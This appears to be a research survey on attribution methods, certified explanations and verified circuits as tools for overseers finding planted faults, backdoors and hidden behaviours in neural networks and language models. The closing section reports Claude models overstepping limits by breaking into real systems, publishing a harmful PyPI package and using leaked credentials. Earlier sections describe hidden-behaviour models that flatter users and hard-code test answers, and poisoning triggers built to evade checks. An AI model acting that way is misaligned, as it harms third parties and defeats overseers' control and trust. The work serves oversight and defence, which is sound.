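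Methods for longer answers have to account for influence that passes through earlier steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply an ordinary attribution method to each step of the answer. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that each step's scores add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these direct scores, the total influence, including all indirect routes, is

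$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose a model writes an intermediate step that depends 80% on prompt sentence 1 and 20% on sentence 2. Its final answer depends 60% on that step, 10% directly on sentence 1 and 30% directly on sentence 2. Sentence 2 ranks first if we count only direct influence. If we include indirect influence, sentence 1 ranks first, with 10% + 60% × 80% = 58% against 42% for sentence 2. The calculation assumes that influence passes through the steps in fixed proportions. Walker and Ewetz describe this as a simplification, not as a model of the network's internal computation.

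Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities. If the prompt is $p$ and the response is $r$, token *i* scores

$$\log\frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with token } i \text{ unknown})}.$$

The denominator is the average of the response's probability over every token that could stand in position *i*, weighted by each token's probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule gives these weights from next-token probabilities, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline.

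An exact score of this kind can still be unhelpful. For example, a language model might answer "blocked" or "allowed" by the content filter's rule. On message A, words 1 to 3 would all score close to zero, because any two of them are enough for a block. On message B, which also contains the password, the password would score high, because the model would almost certainly answer "blocked" without it.

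*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines how much attention flows from a token to the output, how sharply the output curves as the token's vector changes, and how much the prediction changes when the token is masked. The curvature can detect some effects that gradients miss, but not in a model like the filter, whose output is flat on both sides of a jump.

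The HETA paper tests its method by comparing the attribution given to a relevant passage with that given to an irrelevant one. The paper's formula scales the total attribution to 1, and HETA gives no negative scores, so its result can't exceed 1. The reported results range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must be on another scale, and only the ranking of methods is informative.

| Method | Follows from the definition or a proof | Only measured |
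|---|---|---|
| Walker and Ewetz | Influence runs from earlier to later tokens, and the scores for each step add up to 1 | Average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%, on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters |
| Shilpika and colleagues | The score is the stated ratio under the model's own probabilities | Usefulness, on eight models and seven prompts |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Scores are never negative, and tokens with no attention path to the output score zero | Higher faithfulness than rival methods, on four models |

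In the middle column, only the property for Shilpika and colleagues connects the scores to changes in the model's output. The other properties would hold even if the underlying attributions were unfaithful.

### Proofs about circuits

All these methods attribute a model's output to parts of the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what each part of a network does, attribute it to the network's components, such as neurons, image filters or connections. They look for circuits, which are sets of components that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the network. To test a circuit, they replace the output of every other component with a fixed value, such as zero or its average. They call this patching, and it is similar to masking input features.

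A circuit that works on a few examples can fail on slightly different ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to provide three guarantees:

- **Agreement over an input region.** For every input within a set distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's.
- **Robustness to patching.** On the chosen examples, the outputs stay within $\delta$ whatever values the other components take, as long as some input in a given region could produce those values.
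- **Minimality.** The circuit contains no unnecessary components.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input, and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$. To check patching, they give the copy a separate input and fill in its missing components with values from the full network.

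Minimality is harder to guarantee for components than for features, because adding a component can break a working circuit. In a simplified version of an example from the literature, three components compute the binary values $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The output is 1 when an odd number of these values are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any single component can change the output, but removing both copies of $x_1$ never does. A search that tries one removal at a time would therefore keep two unnecessary components.

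Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit satisfies both of the other guarantees, the patching region contains the input region, and the possible values of different components can be freely combined. One pass through the components then gives a circuit from which no group of components can be dropped.

They compared verified circuits with circuits tested only on sampled inputs. They used TaxiNet, a dataset for guiding aircraft on the ground, and the three image datasets from the work on verified explanations.

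| Dataset | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that agree over the region | Size of verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 19% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 47% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 filters | 28% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 10% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

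All the verified circuits agree over the region by design. The proof takes time, but it makes the circuits only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Circuits based on patching with zeros or averages also did poorly when the patched values could vary, with 33% to 63% passing.

These were small image networks, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such proofs remain hard to scale to modern transformers. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained one for a model the size of GPT-2 by rebuilding it. He removed its normalisation layers, used a simpler form of attention and replaced some attention heads with short programs. He could then verify a circuit with three connections that determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double mark. The proof covers 1,280 prompts and took 67 seconds, but it applies to the rebuilt model, not the original.

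But on a similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, the circuit matched the correct answers exactly only when it kept all 144 attention heads. If a behaviour is spread this widely, an exact circuit may be too large for an overseer to learn much from it.

### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

The choice of examples can also determine which circuit a search finds. *Certified Circuits* addresses this with smoothing. It deletes each example with probability $p$, runs an ordinary circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs agree on whether a component is in or out of the circuit, the method certifies that result. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out.

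The certificate covers any combination of up to $r$ added, removed or replaced examples. With probability at least $p^r$, the random deletions remove every example that differs between the two datasets, and the search then receives the same data either way. A component's share of the runs can therefore change by at most $1-p^r$. The majority stays the same if $\tau-(1-p^r)$ is at least one half, which gives

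$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

With the image settings, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the radius is one edit. The largest reported radius is 59, which requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run.

The theorem states that certified decisions stay the same, which is slightly too strong. As with certified pixels, a small change can't reverse a decision, barring sampling error, but it can make the procedure abstain. Suppose the search always includes a component, but someone adds an example whose presence makes the search drop it. The share of searches that include the component falls from 100% to 60%, so it is no longer in the circuit.

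On GPT-2 Small, certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and equally accurate on prompts like those used to find them. In one task, the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The certified circuit kept 13% of the model's connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit, and both reached 100% accuracy.

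The image results are less impressive than they look. Certified circuits from the image network ResNet-101 reached 94% accuracy on a collection of difficult photographs, while the full network reached 7%. But the test gave each circuit only photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The large gap in accuracy also means that the circuits aren't reproducing the network's behaviour.

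When the procedure abstains on a component and leaves it out of the circuit, it can hide what an overseer wants to find. In the circuit for digital watches, the omitted components responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. *Certified Circuits* treats their removal as an improvement. But if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit omits that shortcut, and the list of components on which the procedure abstained would be more useful to the overseer.

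A certificate for a few edits also gives little assurance about a different kind of example. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 on variants of the same sentence-completion task. A circuit found with sentences about two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler text and −0.62 on sentences about three people. Moving to a new variant replaces every example, which is far outside any certified radius.

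### A neuron for the password

A certified circuit can give an overseer a way to intervene that an input mask doesn't. Suppose the content filter is a network with two neurons. Neuron C outputs 1 if the message contains at least two of words 1 to 3, neuron P outputs 1 if it contains the password, and the filter blocks the message if C − P is positive. An overseer who finds P can fix its output at zero so that the password stops working, even without learning the password. An input explanation covers one message at a time and doesn't show which part of the network to disable.

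Whether the circuit includes P depends on the region. On messages without the password, P always outputs zero, so C alone matches the filter. If the patching guarantee covers all messages, P could also output 1, which would change the result, so P must be in the circuit. The verifier can establish this without anyone suggesting a password, but only for a network small enough to verify over the whole domain.

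*Certified Circuits* works on larger models but needs a dataset of examples. If the dataset contains only ordinary messages, P has no effect on the model's output for any of them, so a search that selects components by their effect will leave P out every time. The procedure then certifies P as outside the circuit, and adding one message with the password can't make it certify P as inside. That would take many such messages, and an overseer who had them would already know about the password.

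## Experiments on finding planted faults with attributions

Attributions would be most useful to an overseer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model. To test them in that situation, researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether explanations reveal it. The results depend largely on whether the explained inputs contain the feature that triggers the fault, and on whether the reviewer knows to look for it.

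### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. The researchers trained networks with faults of this kind on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class one of three signals: a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class. A clean network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

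They then compared attribution maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
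| Clean network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean networks on a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and clean networks on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag and has tagged images will see it highlighted in the faulty network's maps, but also in those of the clean network, which doesn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the clean network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault, as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

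An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in this case. Their numbers support this most clearly for guided backpropagation, whose maps were very similar for the two networks. The other three methods scored below 0.4, so their maps did differ. The engineer has only one network to look at, though, and the measure doesn't show whether maps from two clean networks would differ just as much.

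The blur was harder to detect than the tag. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on the blur, even on blurred images.

### What reviewers did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on irrelevant signals.

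Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influence functions' results. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, warning |
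|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the faulty classifier, and only when warned. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty classifier one point below the clean one, with or without a warning. But their rating of 3 was neutral, so a hospital that relied on such reviewers could still use the faulty model.

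Other studies with people also give little support to attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large one by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which the maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

### Traces that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the measures and the conclusion. They built ideal maps and maps of pure noise, and found that the similarity measures hardly distinguished the two. When they compared each map with the correct one, the ideal maps scored 1.00 and the noise maps scored 0.97.

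Their own test replaces the human reviewer with a trained classifier. For each kind of fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. Depending on the fault, the faulty networks relied on a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole image. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each type, then had to decide whether single explanations from the other 60 networks came from faulty ones. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier had found no useful information.

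With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that had no planted signal and belonged to classes the fault didn't concern. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these maps that a person could have used.

Training on faulty data can therefore change a network's maps even for unaffected images. But the classifier needed 70 networks with the same fault to learn from, and an overseer who can train those already knows the fault. The approach is better suited to checking for a recurring fault, such as a hospital tag that many suppliers' networks might rely on.

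Some faults leave no such traces. With an empty baseline, the content filter's Shapley values on ordinary messages match those of a filter without the password, so a classifier trained on these values could do no better than chance.

### Photographs that contain the trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave attribution methods a much easier task. They planted 12 triggers in the image network ResNet-50. One was a smiley emoji, which made the network label almost any photograph "bullfrog". Another was a green star, which made it label wallets "orangutan". These two triggers worked at least 95% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

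The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs that already had a trigger pasted into them, and measured how closely each method's map matched the trigger's position. They compared the results with those of a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and sampled Shapley values were among the methods that did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The score counts the whole trigger as correct, so it may penalise a method that accurately shows a network using only part of the trigger.

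Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that need no triggered photographs. These feature-synthesis methods generate or search for image patterns that push the network towards a chosen class. In a survey, 1,000 people looked at the resulting images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as giving it the texture of elephant skin.

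Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than attribution methods with less data. The synthesis methods did need less data, but they were also given the class that each trigger produced. An overseer without that information would have to search all 1,000 classes. The two sets of scores also aren't directly comparable, since nobody in the survey saw an attribution map.

### Triggers in text

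Attributions have given clearer signals for triggers in text, again when the text contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that trigger tokens received more attribution in models with a planted trigger than in clean models. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes an alarm that scores each text by its strongest attention and gradient signals. The combined scores clearly separated film-review sentences containing the trigger from ordinary ones. Such an alarm can catch an unknown trigger, but only when the trigger appears in a text being checked.

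Finding the internal features that control a trigger is a different problem. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models that switch to French when a prompt contains the trigger. In layer 31 of a model with 8 billion parameters, three features ranked in the top 20 by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But a feature in such a late layer can score high because it helps produce French words, even if it doesn't control the trigger. An overseer who disabled only the highest-scoring features might leave the trigger working.

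### Explanations that the model writes

In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) studied language models that label a text and write a short reason for the label. The model generates these reasons like any other text. They aren't feature attributions, and they may not describe what caused the label.

The main check, Groundedness Drift, measures how well the reason given for a label matches the input text. It counts how many of the reason's content words occur in the text and compares the reason with each clause. When a trigger forces a label that the text doesn't support, the reason often matches the text poorly. The user needs 256 ordinary examples to set a threshold, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

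The researchers tested two models with 7 billion parameters on five datasets and four kinds of trigger, which makes 40 combinations. Before the check, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. On four of the datasets, the check reduced this to 1.9% or less. On the fifth, a set of news articles, 1% to 10% of the attacks still succeeded in seven of the eight combinations, and 50% succeeded in the eighth. The target was to reject at most 5% of ordinary inputs, and the check rejected no more than 3.7%.

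These results apply to attackers who haven't prepared for the check. In a further test on the news articles, Liu and Zou trained one of the models to give reasons that matched the text even when a trigger determined the label. With the threshold set to reject 10% of ordinary inputs, 69% to 92% of attacks got through.

A more elaborate check prompts the model for exact quotations that support its label, then runs the model on the quotations alone, on the text without them and on separate parts of the text. This resembles the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for attributions. The check reduced the share of successful attacks to between 46% and 63%, which Liu and Zou consider too high for automatic blocking. They describe explanations as "useful traces, not certificates", and point out that this check uses the compromised model to verify itself and that five datasets and four kinds of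 attack can't support a universal guarantee.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Many faults that worry overseers of language models are broader than a wrong label. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained further not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

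None of the 13 toolsets included input attribution, so the experiment can't show how well attribution would have worked. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second AI model to write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue. Tools that read or change the model's internal activations helped on some models and worsened results on others.

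In one behaviour, which resembles a trigger, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools based on internal activations helped find it. Several of these tools read activations from 50 general prompts, which may not have set off the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another when it used a tool that makes the model write messages as the user. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this. Attributions for the same general prompts would probably have missed the behaviour too.

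Finding relevant evidence wasn't always enough either. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, one tool picked out internal features related to the format of such problems. But the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Even an accurate attribution could fail in this way if the investigator doesn't know how to interpret it.

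### Certified attributions and the missing experiment

Of these experiments, only the one by Wang and Jia used a certified attribution. Their method, EnsembleSHAP, found far more of the trigger words in long film reviews than Shapley values did. The difference was smaller on short review sentences (98% against 90%) and news articles (93% against 87%). All the texts contained the trigger and had been attacked successfully. The percentages were measured on a voting classifier and are not guaranteed minimums.

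Verified explanations have helped detect errors that were not planted. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that wrong predictions tend to have longer explanations. For one network that reads handwritten digits, explanations averaged 399 pixels for wrong predictions and 177 for correct ones.

The researchers then trained a classifier to spot wrong predictions from the explanation's size and the network's confidence. It was right 82% of the time on digits and 73% on traffic signs, in samples where half the predictions were wrong. But size alone was about as informative as confidence alone, which can be computed with a single run of the network. Size had a clearer advantage over confidence in recognising unsuitable inputs, such as traffic signs given to the digit network.

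A planted trigger might not produce a long explanation. Networks tend to learn triggers very strongly, as Casper and colleagues note, and a prediction that is hard to change needs fewer fixed pixels.

None of these studies tested whether a certificate helps reviewers find a fault they don't know about. Researchers could now run this experiment on image networks, because Casper and colleagues have already planted triggers in ResNet-50 and the pixel certificates of Anani and colleagues work with any attribution method.

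Researchers could train many networks, leave half of them clean and give the others a variety of faults. They would randomly assign reviewers to see one of four things:

- the predictions alone
- an ordinary attribution map
- an average of 100 maps of noisy copies
- the same average with certified pixels marked

The averaged map matters because certification involves smoothing, which might help reviewers even without a certificate. Some reviewers in each group would get images that contain the trigger, and the rest would get only ordinary images. All of them would decide whether the network is faulty and, if so, name the fault, so the researchers could count both missed faults and false alarms. If reviewers found 50% of the faults with one kind of map and 70% with another, the researchers would need about 90 independent judgments of faulty networks per group to detect the difference reliably.

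Proofs of sufficiency would need a separate experiment on much smaller networks. Reviewers in that experiment should also see the verifier's counterexamples, which could include the trigger. A comparison group should get the results of an ordinary search for inputs that change the prediction, run with the same amount of computing time.

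## Which harmful behaviours the guarantees cover

An overseer who reviews a single decision mostly needs to know whether it depended on a feature the model shouldn't use, such as an applicant's sex or a hospital tag. An overseer searching for unknown faults may need to find a trigger that ordinary inputs lack, different behaviour on new data, or harm that builds up over many steps. An explanation supplied by the developer may be misleading.

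In the table below, "yes" means that a certificate can settle whether the behaviour occurs for the inputs it covers, and "partly" means that it gives useful evidence in some cases.

| Certificate | Forbidden feature in the input | Trigger absent from the input | New data | Misleading explanation | Harm over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable attribution map | No | No | No | No | No |
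| Shapley values within a stated error | Partly | If the baseline contains it | No | If the auditor sets the baseline | No |
| Proof of sufficiency, whole domain | Yes | If it would reverse the decision | Yes, for the same model | Yes, with the model's weights | No |
| Proof of sufficiency, small ball | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Stability when features are added | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
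| Stability rate, or sufficiency for most completions | Partly | If the samples often contain it | If it resembles the samples | Partly | One step at a time |
| Merlin-Arthur precision | Partly | If the test inputs contain it | If it resembles the test inputs | If the auditor supplies Morgana | No |
| Votes on random selections of words | Partly | Once someone uses it | No | Partly | No |
| Verified circuit | Partly | If the region contains it | Within the region | Yes, with the model's weights | No |

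The row for whole-domain proofs looks best, but verifiers can produce such proofs only for small networks.

### Features the model should not use

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a forbidden feature by fixing every other feature and letting that one vary, much as La Malfa and colleagues tested for reliance on names. A counterexample might be two loan applicants who differ only in sex and get different answers. If the feature has only a few possible values, the auditor can run the model on each one. A verifier becomes useful when the forbidden features form a large group, such as all the pixels of a hospital tag.

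The result applies to only one decision. For example, removing word 1 doesn't change the content filter's decision on message A, but it would change the decision on a message containing only words 1 and 2. An auditor therefore has to test many decisions. A proof about an applicant's sex also doesn't cover other columns, such as occupation, that a model could use as a substitute.

If the baseline is a fixed input and a feature's estimated Shapley value is larger than its error bound, the feature must change the output for at least one combination of the other features. A value near zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel. A stable map is even weaker evidence, since maps of clean networks also highlighted the planted tags.

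### Two models with identical test results

Triggers that don't appear in ordinary inputs are harder to find. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that no statistic calculated from ordinary inputs, their correct labels and the model's predictions can rule them out. This includes accuracy and conformal coverage, which is how often a model's list of plausible labels includes the right one.

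They propose a second kind of certificate, based on how sensitive the model is to each feature on average. Its fidelity score $F$ is the cosine similarity between this sensitivity profile and a reference profile, so 1 means that the two have the same proportions. The theorem states that, for any fidelity gap below 1 and any loss of accuracy below 50 percentage points, there are two models with these properties:

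- Every prediction-based certificate gives the same result for both.
- Their fidelity scores differ by at least the chosen gap.
- On some later data, one is less accurate than the other by at least the chosen loss.

The proof uses a feature $v$ that is always 0 in the certification data, which the paper calls a dormant coordinate. If the clean model's score is $s(x)$, the compromised model's score is

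$$s'(x) = s(x) + W\,v(x).$$

The two models agree exactly while $v$ is 0. When $v$ becomes 1, the compromised model's score shifts by $W$, which can reverse its predictions. The filter's password works in much the same way.

For a linear model, the fidelity score is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the length of the clean model's list of weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. If the clean model supplies the reference profile, the compromised model has

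$$F = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+W^2}}.$$

Shakhovska and colleagues tested the construction on artificial data with a planted weight of 8. Both models made the same predictions on the certification data and were right 82% of the time, but the compromised model's fidelity was 0.19. By the formula, the planted weight was about five times $a$. Switching on the dormant feature cut the compromised model's accuracy to 41%. Even when the feature varied slightly in the certification data, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the two models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point, while the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4.

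A monitor that receives only sampled predictions can't tell these two models apart better than chance. From this, Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that an overseer needs access to the model's internal structure, and that without it nobody can certify a closed commercial model against such failures in advance. This goes further than the theorem, because customers of a closed model can usually choose their own inputs, so an auditor could set $v$ to 1 and watch the prediction change. An overseer could find the filter's one-word password this way. Triggers made of many words have too many combinations to try, and internal access could make the search easier.

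### What the explanation certificate misses

The fidelity score requires a trustworthy reference, which in the theorem is the clean model's own profile. An overseer who receives only the compromised model does not have that profile, and using the compromised model's profile as the reference would give that model a perfect score. Legitimate retraining can also lower the score.

A poisoning experiment shows how hard it is to set a limit. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most, and planted a rare cue in some of the training messages from the widely forwarded class. When 80% of that class's training messages contained the cue, the model misclassified 88% of other messages to which the cue was added, up from 28% without poisoning. Accuracy on validation data that also contained the cue rose from 73% to 89%, so the model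 appeared to be improving.

The profile's distance from the reference, $1-F$, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The paper presents this as evidence that the explanation certificate tracks the attack. But the paper's limit for a valid certificate is 0.20, so the poisoned classifier would have passed at every strength tested. An unpoisoned classifier trained on only 300 messages had a distance of 0.33 and would have failed. By the formula for linear models, a limit of 0.20 allows any planted weight up to three-quarters of $a$.

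The certificate also relies on the trigger having an effect on the gradient. In the linear construction, the gradient for $v$ is $W$ on every input, even when $v$ is 0, so ordinary inputs reveal the planted weight. A single ReLU unit can hide it. Suppose the compromised model instead computes

$$s'(x) = s(x) + W\max(0,\,v(x)-0.5).$$

On ordinary inputs, the gradient for $v$ is now zero. Both models have the same profile there, so both get a fidelity score of 1, but setting $v$ to 1 still shifts the output score by $W/2$. The content filter has the same kind of threshold. The reference inputs would expose the trigger only if they included values of $v$ above 0.5, and an overseer who had such inputs could usually see the effect in the predictions.

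Shakhovska and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, which they adapted to the Telegram task. When they planted a trigger phrase in 20% of one class's training messages, adding the phrase to messages from the other class changed the model's answer to the attacker's choice 99% of the time, compared with 39% without poisoning. Coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%.

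The researchers also computed Integrated Gradients on clean messages, and the resulting profile showed no sign of the trigger either. They call the result a boundary case because the messages they explained did not contain the trigger. They ran each level of poisoning only once.

### New data

The Telegram data also shows that a classifier can get worse without an attack when conditions change. A classifier trained on 2,400 messages from January was right 84% of the time that month but only 65% in May, and its coverage fell from 93% to 82%. The distance between its profile and the reference was 0.18 in every month, evidently because it is calculated from the classifier's weights and not the new messages. An overseer who watched only the explanation certificate would have missed the decline.

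A proof of sufficiency over the whole domain holds for new data as long as the model stays the same. The content filter will block any future message that contains words 1 and 2 and lacks the password. But the proof doesn't show that blocking such messages will still be right. If spammers change their vocabulary, the filter can become useless without breaking any guarantee.

Sampled certificates are more fragile. A set of features that fixes the prediction for 98% of last year's applicants may fix it for a much smaller share of this year's, and the certificate does not show the change.

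### How many explanations an auditor needs

Developers can also train models to give misleading attributions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how much data an auditor needs to find out whether a developer's explanations match the model. Their auditor receives a random sample of inputs with the model's decision and the developer's explanation for each, but can't choose inputs or inspect the model. A consumer group that pools its members' rejection letters would be in this position.

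In their framework, an explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the input $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ there. For example, the region could be all messages that contain words 1 and 2, and the rule could be "always block". The explanation's local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

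The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. To check one of them, the auditor needs other inputs that fall in the same region. The cost therefore depends on the locality $\lambda$, which is the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region any explanation uses. Apart from logarithmic factors, a sample of size

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

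is enough, where $\epsilon_1$ is the permitted relative error in the threshold $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the share of bad explanations. The lower bound is similar. With fewer than roughly $1/\lambda$ inputs, every auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some combination of model and explanations.

The regions can become extremely small when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. In their example, an explanation for a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule. If the rule is wrong for less than a sixth of the data in the ball, the ball contains at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. That is at most one input in 19,683 with 10 dimensions, and one in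 1.2 billion with 20. With 20 dimensions, an auditor would therefore have to wait for more than a billion inputs, on average, to get one that tests the explanation.

Real data may be easier than this constructed example, especially tabular data, where one rule can cover many people. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that a pixel map made for one photograph would hardly apply to any other. Their results don't cover Shapley values, which don't come with a region or a rule.

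Passing the audit is also only a minimum requirement. If the password is rare in real messages, the rule "always block" has a tiny local loss and passes easily.

Permission to query the model helps an auditor greatly, because the auditor can then create altered inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up, and the work required no longer depends on $\lambda$. Estimating a stability rate to within 10 percentage points takes 150 runs per explanation, and an auditor who sets the baseline can recompute Shapley values. Checking a proof of sufficiency, however, requires the model's weights. A certificate is therefore most useful against a dishonest developer when the auditor can reproduce it and confirm that the tested model is the deployed one.

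### Claude's attacks on real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated.

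Much of the evidence suggested that the system was real. When Anthropic showed each result of the model's actions separately to other copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model clearly made that judgment about only 1%.

Anthropic then edited the evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. With signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, compared with about 11% without them. But it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns either way.

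This experiment resembles a feature attribution in which the features are pieces of evidence and the output is what the model does next. A certified version could have estimated, with a stated error, how often the model would still take the action after pieces of evidence were removed at random. That would have been a useful check on the model's own account of why it acted. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic now considers that claim too strong because the only evidence for it was what the model had written.

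Removing evidence would still not have revealed what made the model stop. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route to upload the package, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic had to choose what to add, because masking parts of the original transcript can't produce that line, just as masking message A can't produce the password.

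The effect of a sentence also faded as the model continued. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. A certificate for one action may therefore not apply a few actions later.

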